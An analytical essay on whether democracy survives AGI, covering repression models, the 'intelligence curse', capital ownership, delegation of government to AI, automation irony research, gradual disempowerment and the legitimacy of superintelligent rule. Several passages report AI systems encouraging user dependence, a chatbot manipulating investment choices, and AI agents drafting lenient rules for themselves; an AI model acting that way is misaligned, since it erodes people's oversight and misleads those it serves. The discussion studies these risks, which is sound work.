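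Repression always succeeds in the basic model, but it costs the rich a share κ of their income. They compare this with the cost of democracy, in which they would pay a share τ of their income in tax but get a little of it back, since everybody receives the same payment. To a rich person this payment is worth (τ − C)δ/θ of their income. The rich therefore prefer repression to democracy when

κ < τ − (τ − C)δ/θ.

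Suppose that the rich are a tenth of the population (δ = 0.1) and that C = τ²/2. The extra waste C′(τ) is then τ, and the poor choose a tax rate of (θ − 0.1)/0.9. If the rich receive half of all income, this rate is 44 per cent, and the rich will accept repression that costs them up to about 38 per cent of their income. If they receive 90 per cent, they will accept a cost of up to 83 per cent of their income.

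| Income share of the rich (θ) | Tax the poor would choose (τ) | Income wasted (C) | Rich prefer repression if it costs them less than | Revolt pays if it destroys less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 10% | 38% | 50% |
| 90% | 89% | 40% | 83% | 90% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 95% | 100% |

AGI could move a country down this table by reducing the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work. *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (Boix 2021) reports that the American labour share has fallen from about 64 per cent in the postwar decades to 58 per cent. Under full automation it would approach zero. If a tenth of the population also owned all the capital, the country would be in the bottom row.

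But the last column rises too. Inequality gives the rich more reason to repress and the poor more reason to revolt, so inequality alone does not decide the outcome. The cost of repression matters more. If it costs 20 per cent of their income, the rich in this example prefer repression to democracy in every row. At 60 per cent they prefer democracy in the first row and repression in the other two, and at 96 per cent they prefer democracy in all three. The pessimistic conclusion therefore holds only if repression is cheap or if a revolt would do so little damage that even the vote would not satisfy the poor. In the second case, the rich repress them whatever the cost. In the middle row this happens when a revolt would destroy less than about 54 per cent of output.

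AGI could plausibly reduce what a government loses by repressing its citizens. A government that jails striking workers loses their work, but it would lose almost nothing if machines did the work anyway. Boix adds that better information about citizens allows a regime to target its opponents individually, which takes fewer resources than a general crackdown and is less likely to provoke a backlash. Repression also depends on people who are willing to carry it out. In Romania in 1989, the army sided with the demonstrators. Automated forces could remove the risk of such a defection.

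The model leaves out a great deal. For example, Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that real armies often have interests of their own. They also acknowledge that, when they were writing, nobody had seriously tested their explanation against its rivals, some of which are less gloomy. In one, elites create democracy because it leads to policies that make everyone better off, so they might want to keep it even if they had nothing to fear from the poor.

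Acemoglu and Robinson expected democracy to have a bright future. One of their main reasons was that education and skills were becoming more valuable relative to land and machines, which tends to narrow the gap between elites and citizens. AGI would reverse this trend.

### A valley between industrialisation and automation

Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners had more to fear from democracy than industrialists did, and less to lose by using force against it. Voters can tax land heavily because owners cannot move it, and fighting damages a field less than it damages a factory and its suppliers. This may help explain why democracy was rare in agrarian states and spread with industry.

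Automation could bring back pre-industrial conditions. The owner of a robot workforce would have no use for public schools and little reason to worry about a strike. Most people might live on welfare payments, which would give them a strong reason to vote for heavy redistribution and the owner a strong reason to stop them. On this view, democracy belongs to the period between industrialisation and widespread automation, and two centuries of democratic progress are weak evidence that it will last, because many earlier trends reversed after a century or two.

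People may have some leverage over rulers even when the economy doesn't depend on industrial labour. In many early societies, which had no industry, councils shared power with rulers. Unlike a landed estate, an automated economy would depend on data centres and power lines, which a few determined people can damage, so unrest might still be a serious economic threat unless machines could also guard this infrastructure.

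*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes how AGI and humanoid robots might end the long-standing mutual dependence between the owners of capital and the skilled people and labourers who work for them. A country's output, inventions and military strength would no longer depend on the size of its population. Elites would then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to fund a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. They might withdraw into isolated "palace households". If a whole country relied on one company's AI, the company might even gain leverage over the country by threatening to cut off access, much as a union threatens to strike.

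Carvalho presents this as a tail risk, an unlikely but extreme outcome. More competition among AI companies would not prevent it, because workers lose their leverage however many companies sell the machines that replace them. But the account depends on elites acting almost entirely on material self-interest. Many rich people support schools and hospitals they will never use, and some would presumably still do so after AGI.

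It is also uncertain whether AGI would make labour worthless. Dorrell describes a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages may rise forever if automation is slow enough. Wages collapse if machines eventually learn to do everything people can, and may collapse earlier if automation outpaces investment. The economist Daniel Susskind thinks people may still prefer human teachers and artists, or insist for moral reasons on human doctors and politicians. Such jobs would provide an income but probably not much leverage, since a government can withstand a strike by artists, for example.

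### The oil comparison

Some governments can already grow rich without much help from their citizens. The Gulf monarchies earn most of their money from oil, tax their citizens lightly and do not let them choose their rulers. Political scientists call it a resource curse when a country's natural wealth harms its politics or economy. Some writers on AI now warn of an "intelligence curse", in which governments and companies get their income from AI in the same way and lose interest in the people around them. Von Knebel cites evidence that oil-based economies are more likely to return to authoritarianism after trying democracy. Rulers in such places may still provide generous services to keep people content, and von Knebel suspects that autocracies of this kind could be the most stable.

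At least two explanations have been offered for why oil might have this effect, and they have different implications for AI. In the first, rulers with oil do not need their citizens' work or taxes, and the same would be true of rulers with AGI. The second depends on whether the rich can move their wealth. Voters could tax an oil field heavily because it cannot leave the country, so its owners resist democracy. Owners of businesses that can move abroad have less reason to resist it.

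Boix expects AI to make wealth more mobile, because digital know-how can go almost anywhere. In the worked example, suppose capital leaves so readily that any given tax wastes twice as much income. If the rich receive 90 per cent of all income, the poor choose a tax rate of 44 per cent instead of 89, and the rich will accept repression that costs up to 42 per cent of their income instead of 83. Democracy would be safer, but voters would gain less from it. Acemoglu and Robinson warn that if democracy can deliver nothing, it may not prevent a revolt. Wealth may also be less mobile than Boix expects, because much of AI's value lies in data centres and power plants, which are almost as hard to move as an oil field.

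Researchers also dispute whether oil causes autocracy. Comparisons between countries generally show that oil-rich ones are less democratic. But when researchers follow the same countries over time, some find no such effect, and others find one mainly since the 1970s, when many governments nationalised their oil industries. Oil states may have been autocratic for other reasons, including the regimes they had before they found oil. Norway was an established democracy when it found oil in the North Sea and has remained one.

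Perhaps a windfall tends to strengthen whatever regime receives it. That would help established democracies but harm people living under dictators. Norway's oil windfall is only a partial guide to AGI, though, since Norwegians kept their jobs and still pay a great deal of tax.

### Are rich democracies safe?

Boix gives the most important empirical reason to doubt the pessimists. Democracy broke down 69 times between 1800 and 2007, half of them in countries with an income per person below $2,500 (in 1996 dollars), a third in countries between $2,500 and $5,000, and none above $10,000. AI should make rich democracies richer. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them, so a wealthy person has less reason to overthrow a government over taxes. Boix cites research in which this effect is strong enough to cancel out the danger from inequality.

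The impressive survival record of rich democracies may not apply to AGI, because all of them became rich in economies that depended on human work. There has never been a rich democracy whose citizens' work was no longer needed. The Gulf monarchies come closest, but they were never democracies, so they don't show whether one would survive. Acemoglu and Robinson add that researchers have not established that high incomes cause democracy, since good economic institutions might produce both.

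The data also stop in 2007. Von Knebel reports that 42 countries were becoming more autocratic in 2023. According to research von Knebel cites, economic development makes a country less likely to begin this shift but does not protect it once the shift has begun, and only about a fifth of democracies that begin it avoid a complete breakdown.

Boix also argues that if automation hurts most voters, politicians who want to win elections will respond, for example by paying for retraining, redistributing income or slowing the technology down. Boix calls this process "re-equilibration" and says that it works only if the shock is not too large or abrupt. The argument is therefore much more reassuring if the transition takes twenty years than if there is an intelligence explosion.

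Democracy also needs politicians who answer to voters. In the United States, the richest 0.01 per cent of households gave between 10 and 15 per cent of all federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, but 40 per cent in 2012. These households gave roughly as much as the trade unions in the 1980s, and four times as much by 2012. American workers kept the vote over these decades but lost much of their organised leverage. Automation could continue this trend in a country, so that its elections remain honest but have less and less influence on policy.

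Boix distinguishes two degrees of automation, and most of this optimism concerns the milder one, in which highly skilled people keep their jobs. In 2021 he considered this the most probable outcome. Under full automation, even the highly skilled lose out, and the only division is between people who own capital and people who do not. AGI would bring the economy close to full automation.

### Norms and law

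People may support democracy because they think it is fair, or obey a court because they accept its authority. If such attitudes are strong, democracy could outlive the conditions that produced it. Retired people are an encouraging example, because politicians compete hard for their votes even though they do no paid work and are unlikely to fight in a war.

Norms like these fit easily into Acemoglu and Robinson's model, which allows for elites who value democracy for its own sake. If the rich in the worked example had 90 per cent of all income and would give up a fifth of theirs to live in a democracy, they would accept repression that cost up to about 63 per cent of their income, down from 83 per cent without that preference. This would matter a great deal if repression cost 70 per cent of their income, but hardly at all if it cost 5 per cent.

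Acemoglu and Robinson also explain why institutions can last after the balance of power has changed. The English Parliament removed James II in 1688 with the help of a Dutch army, which it could not rely on in every later dispute. It used its brief advantage to change the rules so that later kings needed its consent. People also come to depend on existing rules. After Britain extended the vote in 1867, the Conservatives and Liberals set up clubs and networks of organisers across the country that would have been worthless without elections. Their members therefore had a reason to defend elections and were already organised to do so.

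But a defence of this kind also relies on leverage. If a president ignored a ruling, the court would need officials to refuse to go along with it, and perhaps crowds and strikes as well. Retired people can rely on younger citizens to do these things, but if everyone were in the position of the retired, there would be nobody to rely on.

Democratic norms may also weaken when people lose their jobs. According to MIT's *Retooling to help democracy revive*, the economist Daron Acemoglu, co-author of the model, thinks the loss of industrial jobs since about 1980 has alienated part of the American working class from the country's institutions. Dorrell notes that trust in political institutions also fell in Portugal, Greece and Spain as unemployment rose in the early 2010s. All three countries remained democracies, though, so norms can evidently survive several years of very high unemployment. How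 long they would survive if the jobs never came back is unknown.

### Using leverage while it lasts

Citizens of today's democracies still have both their votes and their jobs, so they could act before AGI arrives. Some workers already have. Hollywood's screenwriters struck for nearly five months in 2023 and won limits on the use of AI in scriptwriting. American dockworkers later demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. They did not get it, but they won protection against fully automated equipment.

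Acemoglu and Robinson's model implies that people whose strength is temporary should insist on lasting changes in who holds power, because they cannot rely on promises. In the late nineteenth century Germany had the best-organised workers' movement in Europe, yet its rulers gave workers a welfare state and only a very limited democracy. Britain and France, where workers were less organised, extended the vote more fully. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that German workers were a constant threat, so they could trust their rulers to keep paying for welfare. If AGI is coming, the strength of today's workers is temporary, so a generous basic income would be worth less to them than secure control over the institutions that set it.

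This strategy has difficulties. Voters may not believe they are about to lose their leverage until it has gone, particularly if employment holds up as well as it has so far. Redistribution is also expensive. Researchers at the International Monetary Fund, whose work Dorrell describes, estimated that a 15 per cent tax on capital income in Britain would reduce inequality but cost households more than twice as much in lost income as it raised in revenue. Companies might also leave a country that taxed AI heavily.

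### Who owns the machines

If most income comes from capital, the simplest way to keep people from becoming dependent is to let them own some of that capital. In the model, θ is high only if a small group owns the machines. If ownership were equal, a falling labour share would not make the rich richer relative to everyone else.

Boix discusses "universal basic capital", a grant of capital to every child at birth. Recipients could spend only the returns, and a tax on robots might fund the grants. A government can also hold the assets on everyone's behalf. Norway's sovereign wealth fund invests the country's oil revenue abroad, and Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. Alternatively, the public could own the technology itself. An essay from Harvard's Ash Center (2024) argues for an AI "public option", a publicly funded counterpart to the private laboratories,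 but says that existing schemes such as America's National AI Research Resource would have to grow about tenfold.

Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an argument that wealth inequality would freeze after AGI. Nobody could get rich by working or founding a company, and everyone would have equally good AI investment advice, so all fortunes would grow at the same rate. On this argument, it would be crucial to spread ownership widely before AGI, because the division of wealth when AGI arrived would last.

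Even an equal distribution of capital might not last, because people spend different shares of what they earn. Suppose all capital earns 20 per cent a year. A family that lives on its investments might spend three-quarters of this return, so its wealth grows by 5 per cent a year. A billionaire who spends a twentieth of the return grows richer by 19 per cent a year. After ten years, the ratio of the billionaire's wealth to the family's would be about three and a half times what it was at the start. Maintaining shared ownership would therefore require continued redistribution, probably through taxes that a democracy would have to keep voting for.

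Ownership also depends on enforcement. In 2016 Alaska's governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's dividend, and in 2017 the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Alaskans could vote for a different governor, and in 2018 they did. Without that option, a citizen's share in a national AI fund would be worth whatever the people running the fund chose to pay. Shares that carried votes on how AI companies use their systems would give citizens some control over those systems as well as an income, and so replace a little of the leverage they had as workers.

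## Handing the work of government to AI

A democracy could also lose control of its government without a coup or an AI disobeying people. Lazar and Pascal describe an "absent-minded" loss of control, in which ministers, judges and voters keep all their formal powers and the AI does only what people ask. Officials would let AGI carry out tasks, then choose them, and finally set priorities, because it would be better at governing than they are. People would still have the right to overrule it, but Lazar and Pascal expect them to stop using that right.

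This can happen without anyone acting foolishly or maliciously, but only if officials keep delegating. They have better reasons to delegate some parts of government than others.

### From doing the work to setting priorities

The claim that AGI is better at governing than people has a clear meaning mainly when somebody has already chosen the policy. A tax office, for example, could compare how much unpaid tax the AI and its human inspectors find, and rely on whichever finds more. No such comparison can settle how much a country should spend on pensions rather than schools, because people disagree about what a good result would be.

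Officials might delegate work to AI even if it were no better than their staff, because it would be cheaper and faster. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how institutions could come to see human deliberation as an expensive source of delay and remove it. Citizens might even encourage this. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Thinking about AI made participants pay more attention to the failings of human decision-makers, and those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI.

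AI could start choosing which tasks the government takes on without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an AI checks every benefit claim in a country and finds 200,000 irregularities, but the agency's investigators have time for only 5,000. The AI ranks the cases, and its ranking determines which rules the agency enforces and against whom.

Something similar may already be happening in war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which helps the American military identify targets. Twenty people using it matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. Commanders still decide whether to strike. But twenty people cannot examine everything that two thousand could, so the system presumably strongly influences which targets they consider.

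Politicians have much less reason to give up setting priorities, since they campaign on them. Lazar and Pascal think politicians might do so if new threats arose faster than people could deal with them. This is plausible for cyberattacks or a pandemic, but hardly for abortion law or the school curriculum.

Politicians could also lose this role without formally giving it up. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Wiblin in a 2025 interview that he expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for AI. Those who use it for everyday business will be more effective than those who don't, and voters may feel better represented, at least at first. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) notes that some British members of parliament already appear to use AI to help write speeches. That is still a long way from letting AI set priorities. But if a minister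 asks an AI for the options, their estimated costs, a recommendation and a speech defending it, little of the decision is left to the minister.

### Why overseers stop using their controls

Lazar and Pascal base their pessimism about human oversight on decades of research on automation. The classic work is *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who studied industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She points out that designers automate a process because they consider the human operator unreliable, then ask the same operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

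People are bad at monitoring automated systems. Even highly motivated people can pay attention to a display for only about half an hour when little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not help much, because they can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Their skills also fade with disuse, and an emergency requires more skill than normal operation. In 1983, Bainbridge worried that automated plants relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Strauch's much later review, *Ironies of Automation*, describes the problems as unresolved. In government, the first officials to oversee an AI would know how to do its work themselves, but their successors might not.

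Bainbridge also thought that if a computer makes decisions because human judgement is not good enough, a person who has to check them has "an impossible task". Suppose that an AI decides 99.9 per cent of benefit claims correctly and an experienced official 99 per cent, that every claim is either valid or invalid, and that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to the official's. When they disagree, the AI is right about ten times as often as the official (0.999 × 0.01 against 0.001 × 0.99). Even if the law requires her signature, an official who wants to get the answer right should therefore almost never overrule the AI, unless she has information that it lacks.

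People also defer to AI when it is usually wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked people obscure film questions that their AI model nearly always got wrong. In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined only 6 per cent. In another, access to the AI reduced correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent but raised average confidence from about 30 to 76. Paying for correct answers and fining for wrong ones made people with AI more careful, but they still admitted ignorance far less often than people without it. The experiments tested only film trivia, and officials who know their field might do better, but ministers often have to decide on matters they know little about.

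Training may help. Kahn and colleagues asked 236 cadets at the American military academy West Point to identify aircraft, then gave them advice from an AI or a human analyst, some of it wrong. The cadets changed their answers little more than half as often as members of the public of similar age and education. Unlike the public, they also paid attention to how well the adviser had been tested. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education explains the difference, though they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent right when practising against the public's 52 per cent, so they needed advice less. If this explains the result, it supports Bainbridge's view that people can oversee a machine only while they can do its job.

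Deferring to a machine is sometimes right. In 1988 the combat system of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, correctly identified an aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and shot it down. Overseers need to know when to trust the machine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists conditions for this: overseers must know that they may overrule the system, practise on cases where it is wrong, have the relevant information in time, and suffer no harm to their careers for overruling it. These conditions are realistic for today's AI, but they help much less if the AI is so good that its overseers can hardly ever tell when it is wrong.

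Even so, Bainbridge thought people could judge whether a computer's decisions were acceptable overall. That overall judgment matters more to democracy than checking individual decisions. Citizens do not need to audit a benefits system to see that it is making families homeless and to demand different rules. They could keep control of the goals long after they lose track of the details, as long as they could see the results and change the law.

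### When AI drafts, interprets and enforces the law

AI could make the law harder to change. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) considers what would happen if AI agents (systems that pursue goals with little supervision) wrote laws, decided cases and punished offenders.

Only a few companies make the most capable models, so the agent that drafts a statute and the agent that interprets it in court might be copies of one model. A court is supposed to catch the legislature's mistakes, but a copy would tend to make the same ones. Kolt calls this a "legal monoculture". An agent might also write rules that apply to itself, such as lenient regulations for the online transactions it carries out.

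AI could write laws faster than people could learn them, or set standards of care that no human could meet. Its judgments might rest on reasoning that people cannot follow. It might also adjust rules in real time. Kolt argues that such rules would lack the generality and publicity that law requires, and would amount to arbitrary power. But AI might strengthen the rule of law by applying the law more consistently than human judges do. Much would depend on whether legislators insisted on laws that people could read.

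Today the police miss most minor offences, and officials overlook many others. AI agents could make enforcement nearly perfect. Kolt fears that this would end civil disobedience and make bad laws harder to reform, since the state could punish people before they could challenge a law in court. Gay men in many countries, for example, could meet and campaign while their relationships were still illegal, partly because the police did not catch most of them.

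Perfect enforcement could also lead to the repeal of bad laws. In his 1869 inaugural address, Ulysses Grant said that nothing gets bad laws repealed as effectively as strict enforcement. If every driver were fined for every minor offence, parliament would probably change the traffic laws within weeks. But this works only if citizens can still change the law and the state enforces it against everyone. Kolt notes that companies could direct their AI agents to overlook certain laws when it suited their business, and that authoritarian governments could use agents against dissidents. Such selective enforcement seems more dangerous than perfect enforcement, because the people with the power to change a bad law would not suffer from it.

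### What governments do with AI now

In 2025 and 2026, governments mostly used AI, or planned to use it, to prepare work for people. In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre passed a law on water meters that ChatGPT had written. Kolt reports that the United Arab Emirates plans to use AI to draft national laws, and that the American Department of Transportation reportedly plans to write regulations with it. The Jamaica Gleaner's *Drafting law in the age of AI* (2026) presents AI as a possible answer to some countries' chronic shortage of people to draft laws, but one with serious drawbacks in the Caribbean, where many laws are not readily available online.

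Some American federal judges use AI to research case law and draft opinions. A few admitted doing so in 2025 only after others pointed out errors in their rulings. *Government to develop AI legal assistants* (So, 2026) reports that the British government wants AI assistants for the Crown Court, and that judges are considering using AI to identify which cases are ready for trial. *Govt to Launch ChatGPT-like AI to Monitor Ministries* (Pakistan Today, 2026) describes a planned system that would track government employees' productivity and look for bottlenecks.

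In all these examples, people make the final decisions, and none of the systems sets a country's priorities. The British and Pakistani plans come closest to letting AI choose tasks, since a system that sorts cases or finds bottlenecks influences what people work on next. Maven is further along and already in use.

The public may not always know when officials delegate work to AI. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* (Marsh, 2026) discusses the tariffs that the Trump administration announced in April 2025, many of which made little sense. People soon found that several chatbots would suggest a formula similar to the one behind the tariffs. This does not prove that officials used a chatbot, but it shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell.

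Governments tend to answer such worries by pointing out that a person remains responsible. According to РАПСИ's *Чиновники отвечают за принятые с помощью ИИ решения* (2026), a Russian news report, a Justice Ministry official said in November that officials are liable for decisions they make with AI. Liability gives officials a reason to be careful, but not the ability to judge the AI's advice. They may also feel safer following the advice than explaining why they ignored it.

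### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2025) argues that the rest of society would change along with government. It describes a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, without any seizure of power. These changes would make delegation within government harder to correct than if the rest of society stayed the same.

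Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways in which people keep institutions working in their interests. Explicit controls are deliberate, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit controls exist because institutions need people to function. Rulers need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and shops have to sell what customers will pay for. Even a destructive ideology needs living followers, which limits the harm it can do to them. AI could remove the implicit controls without anyone repealing a law. The explicit controls would then weaken too, because citizens would have lost much of their leverage.

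The economy, culture and the state can correct one another, as when a government regulates an industry, but they can also influence one another in harmful ways. Tobacco companies, for example, used their money for decades to influence both public attitudes and policy.

Suppose insurers in one country replace most of their claims staff with AI. Rivals that keep their staff have higher costs, so they do the same or go bankrupt. Income tax receipts fall, and the treasury comes to rely on taxing the profits of a few firms. The firms spend some of these profits on lobbying, and on advertising through the AI assistants that most people get their news from. When a party proposes that a person must review every rejected claim, the firms warn that this would reduce the profits that pay for pensions. Many voters depend on those pensions and hear the warning every day, so parliament drops the proposal.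 Banks and hospitals see that no such rule is coming and replace their own staff. The treasury now depends even more on the profits of automated firms, and the next proposal for human review will face stronger opposition.

Attempts to break the loop can shift the problem elsewhere. If the state taxed the firms and paid everyone an income, people would have money again, but the state would gain leverage over them. If it regulated the AI assistants to protect public debate, it would gain power over what people read.

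A loop like this can stop short of total disempowerment. Suppose an initial shock reduces human influence by 10 points on a scale of 100, and each loss causes a further loss 80 per cent as large. The losses are 10, 8, 6.4 and so on, which add up to 50 points. If each loss causes another only half as large, the total is 20. Humans lose all influence only if the losses do not shrink, or shrink very slowly. Kulveit and colleagues make a good case that such feedback exists, but they do not estimate its strength.

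Opposition could weaken it. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful resistance. People respond to what they believe is coming, as when customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money. They might therefore organise against AI long before it could replace them. In the example, the claims staff could strike while the insurers still needed them, and other workers could join because they expected to be replaced next.

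This criticism is partly unfair, since Kulveit and colleagues do discuss why people might fail to coordinate. But their reasons show only that resistance could fail, and it might also make things worse. Duvenaud imagines 30 or 40 per cent of the population unemployed, with plenty of time to block roads, and thinks that a state would restrict their freedoms rather than collapse. Jedlička likewise expects serious conflict, which could reverse or redirect the trend. A slow, quiet loss of control therefore seems less likely than Kulveit and colleagues suggest, but the alternatives include repression as well as reform.

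### Could people take the work back?

Democracies have reversed automation before. In 2006 Dutch campaigners showed that people could tamper with the country's voting machines, and the Netherlands returned to paper and pencil. Germany's constitutional court ruled against voting machines in 2009 because citizens could not check the count without specialist knowledge. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly by using an algorithm, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. The resignation took years to come, even though the victims knew something was wrong. People would have less reason to complain about a system that treated them well while they lost control of it.

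Duvenaud doubts that voting would help. He expects politicians to promise human oversight and then fail to deliver it, because a country that slowed its AI down would fall behind its rivals. This is a serious problem in defence, and perhaps in industrial policy, but much less so in family courts or planning offices, where a slower but more human system would not leave a country vulnerable to its rivals. Voters could probably keep people in charge of much of government if they were willing to pay for it.

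An aligned AI might also warn people that they were losing control. It could tell a minister that she had not rejected its advice for three years and that nobody on her staff could still draft a budget. This would make an unnoticed loss of control much less likely, but only if somebody wanted the warning. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude to find those that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values. Fewer than one in a thousand were severe cases, but users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm more highly than average. A company that trains its AI to please customers may therefore teach it to encourage dependence. A warning also does not remove the pressure of competition. Governments have had clear warnings about climate change for decades, and many still burn coal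 because it is costly to stop alone.

Parliaments have given control of interest rates to independent central banks without ending self-government. But a parliament can change the bank's mandate, and economists disagree enough to offer it a second opinion. If every adviser were a copy of the same AI, a second opinion would be worth little. It may also be harder to protect people from a biased AI than from a biased expert. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoting the worse of two investment funds reduced the share of people who chose the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers paid to persuade had a significantly smaller effect. The chatbot was just as persuasive when people knew that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

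Delegation becomes irreversible when people would need longer to take the work back than the country could go without it being done. The Dutch could return to paper ballots quickly because plenty of people still knew how to count them. If a country needed five years to train new tax inspectors but would run out of money within six months if their work stopped, a newly elected government could not undo the delegation in time. The same would be true if the tax code had become so complicated that only AI could apply it.

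These gaps could open early. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in skills as soon as they believe AI will make those skills worthless, which may be years before it does. Relying on AI can also lead people to rely on it more. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) describes software engineering students who did this when they got stuck while using AI. The study is small and based on self-reports, but a ministry with no experts left would have even fewer alternatives than the students did.

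Bainbridge's remedy for fading skills was to let operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or at least practise on a simulator. A government could similarly have people draft every fifth budget or run one tax district without AI. This would be expensive, and Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more a safeguard costs, the more reason people have to get round it. Bainbridge noted that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get so little practice. A finance ministry would also find the expense hardest to justify for those systems.

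## Would rule by a wiser machine be legitimate?

A country that can no longer take the work of government back from AI is in danger if the AI might fail. But suppose a superintelligence never fails, and governs for everyone's benefit better than any elected body ever has. Schools improve, wars end and nobody goes hungry. People would have no complaint about its decisions. If they still lost something by obeying it, that could only be because the machine had no right to decide for them.

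Even if the machine is aligned, the real rulers could be a few people who direct it. The machine itself rules only if people have told it to use its own judgement on everyone's behalf. The blogger Scott Alexander has written in favour of something close to this. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes his suggestion that if people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they could ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

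### The argument for obeying it

Rule by the knowledgeable, or epistocracy, is an old idea. Plato wanted philosophers to govern, and John Stuart Mill wanted educated people to have extra votes. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters are so incompetent that restricting political participation is justified. A superintelligence would take Brennan's argument to its extreme, as Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out. The argument for its rule can be put like this:

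1. Some political decisions are better than others, whoever makes them.
2. A superintelligence would know which decisions are better more reliably than people do.
3. Greater knowledge gives a claim to authority.
4. A superintelligence would therefore have a claim to rule.

Step 1 is hard to deny. Anyone who prefers a famine policy that feeds people to one that doesn't has already accepted it.

Step 2 is more plausible for some decisions than for others. A superintelligence would presumably know better than a parliament how to stop an epidemic. But Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that what a people wants collectively does not exist independently of the procedures that represent it. Suppose a town has to choose between a library and a swimming pool, and most residents will have no firm view until they have discussed it. The machine could try to predict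 how the discussion would end, but the result might depend on who spoke first and which other options were on the list. There may be no existing collective preference for the machine to know better than the residents do, and its choice of which discussion to simulate would partly determine the answer.

Still, many decisions are more like the epidemic than the library, and for those most of the dispute is about step 3.

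### Objections that depend on human error

The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised "guardianship", rule by a class of people who know best. According to Rost, Dahl thought it practically impossible for any group to have the knowledge and virtue that guardians would need, and pointed out that no identifiable group had shown them. This is a good reason not to be ruled by philosophers or generals. It does not apply to a machine that really has that knowledge and is benevolent, but it is still a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have built one.

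The political theorist Hélène Landemore defends democracy because she thinks it makes better decisions. In her view, a large group of people who think in different ways can outperform individual experts by deliberating together. In a simple model of voting, numbers can also make up for a lack of expertise. If 101 citizens vote on a question with a right answer, and each independently has a 60 per cent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time. With 1,001 citizens, it will almost never be wrong.

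The mistakes have to be unrelated, though, which is why Landemore cares about diversity. Suppose that on one question in ten a common misconception makes each citizen right only 40 per cent of the time. A majority vote in a large electorate will then get nearly all of those questions wrong, so its overall accuracy will be about 90 per cent however many people vote. A machine that is right 99 per cent of the time does better. It could also use all the citizens' opinions as evidence, so it need not lose what they know. Rost notes that Landemore's argument leaves open whether human diversity could make up for a mind that is different in kind. This defence of democracy fails if the machine is wiser than people deliberating together. It shows only that people should keep deliberating until they have very good evidence that such a machine exists.

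### Objections that would remain

The philosopher David Estlund rejects step 3. He uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone who knows more has the right to give orders. A cardiologist might know much better than her neighbour what he should eat, but she has no right to lock his fridge. This would be true even if she were never wrong about diets, so the objection does not depend on experts being fallible.

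A defender of the machine could reply that the neighbour can be left to eat as he likes, but a country cannot have a different tax code for each citizen. Somebody has to decide for everyone, and it should be the most competent candidate. This is a good reason to appoint the machine, but it does not give the machine authority before it has been appointed. If a brilliant economist walked into the treasury and started issuing instructions, officials would be right to have the economist removed, even if the instructions were excellent.

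The legal philosopher Joseph Raz offers a better replacement for step 3. On his account, an authority is legitimate when obeying it helps people do what they already have good reason to do. Someone with good reason to escape a flood, for example, will usually do better by following the evacuation order than by choosing a route herself, even if she doesn't understand the hydrology. But Rost notes that people must still be able to judge the authority's record for themselves. A superintelligence could meet Raz's condition in many areas, provided that people could tell whether it was doing so.

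Thomas Christiano, another philosopher, bases democratic authority on public equality, which requires institutions to treat people as equals in a way those people can recognise. Rule by a machine does surprisingly well on the first requirement, equal treatment, because no citizen would have power over any other, which is more than most democracies can offer. The second, that people can recognise this treatment as equal, is harder to meet. If the machine closes the hospital in one town and expands the one in the next, people in the first town cannot easily tell whether their interests counted as much as their neighbours', whereas anybody can see that each citizen has one vote. Publishing waiting times and death rates for every district would help, but people might disagree about which figures showed equal treatment. Christiano's objection therefore still holds, though it weakens as the machine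 provides more evidence of equal treatment that people can check.

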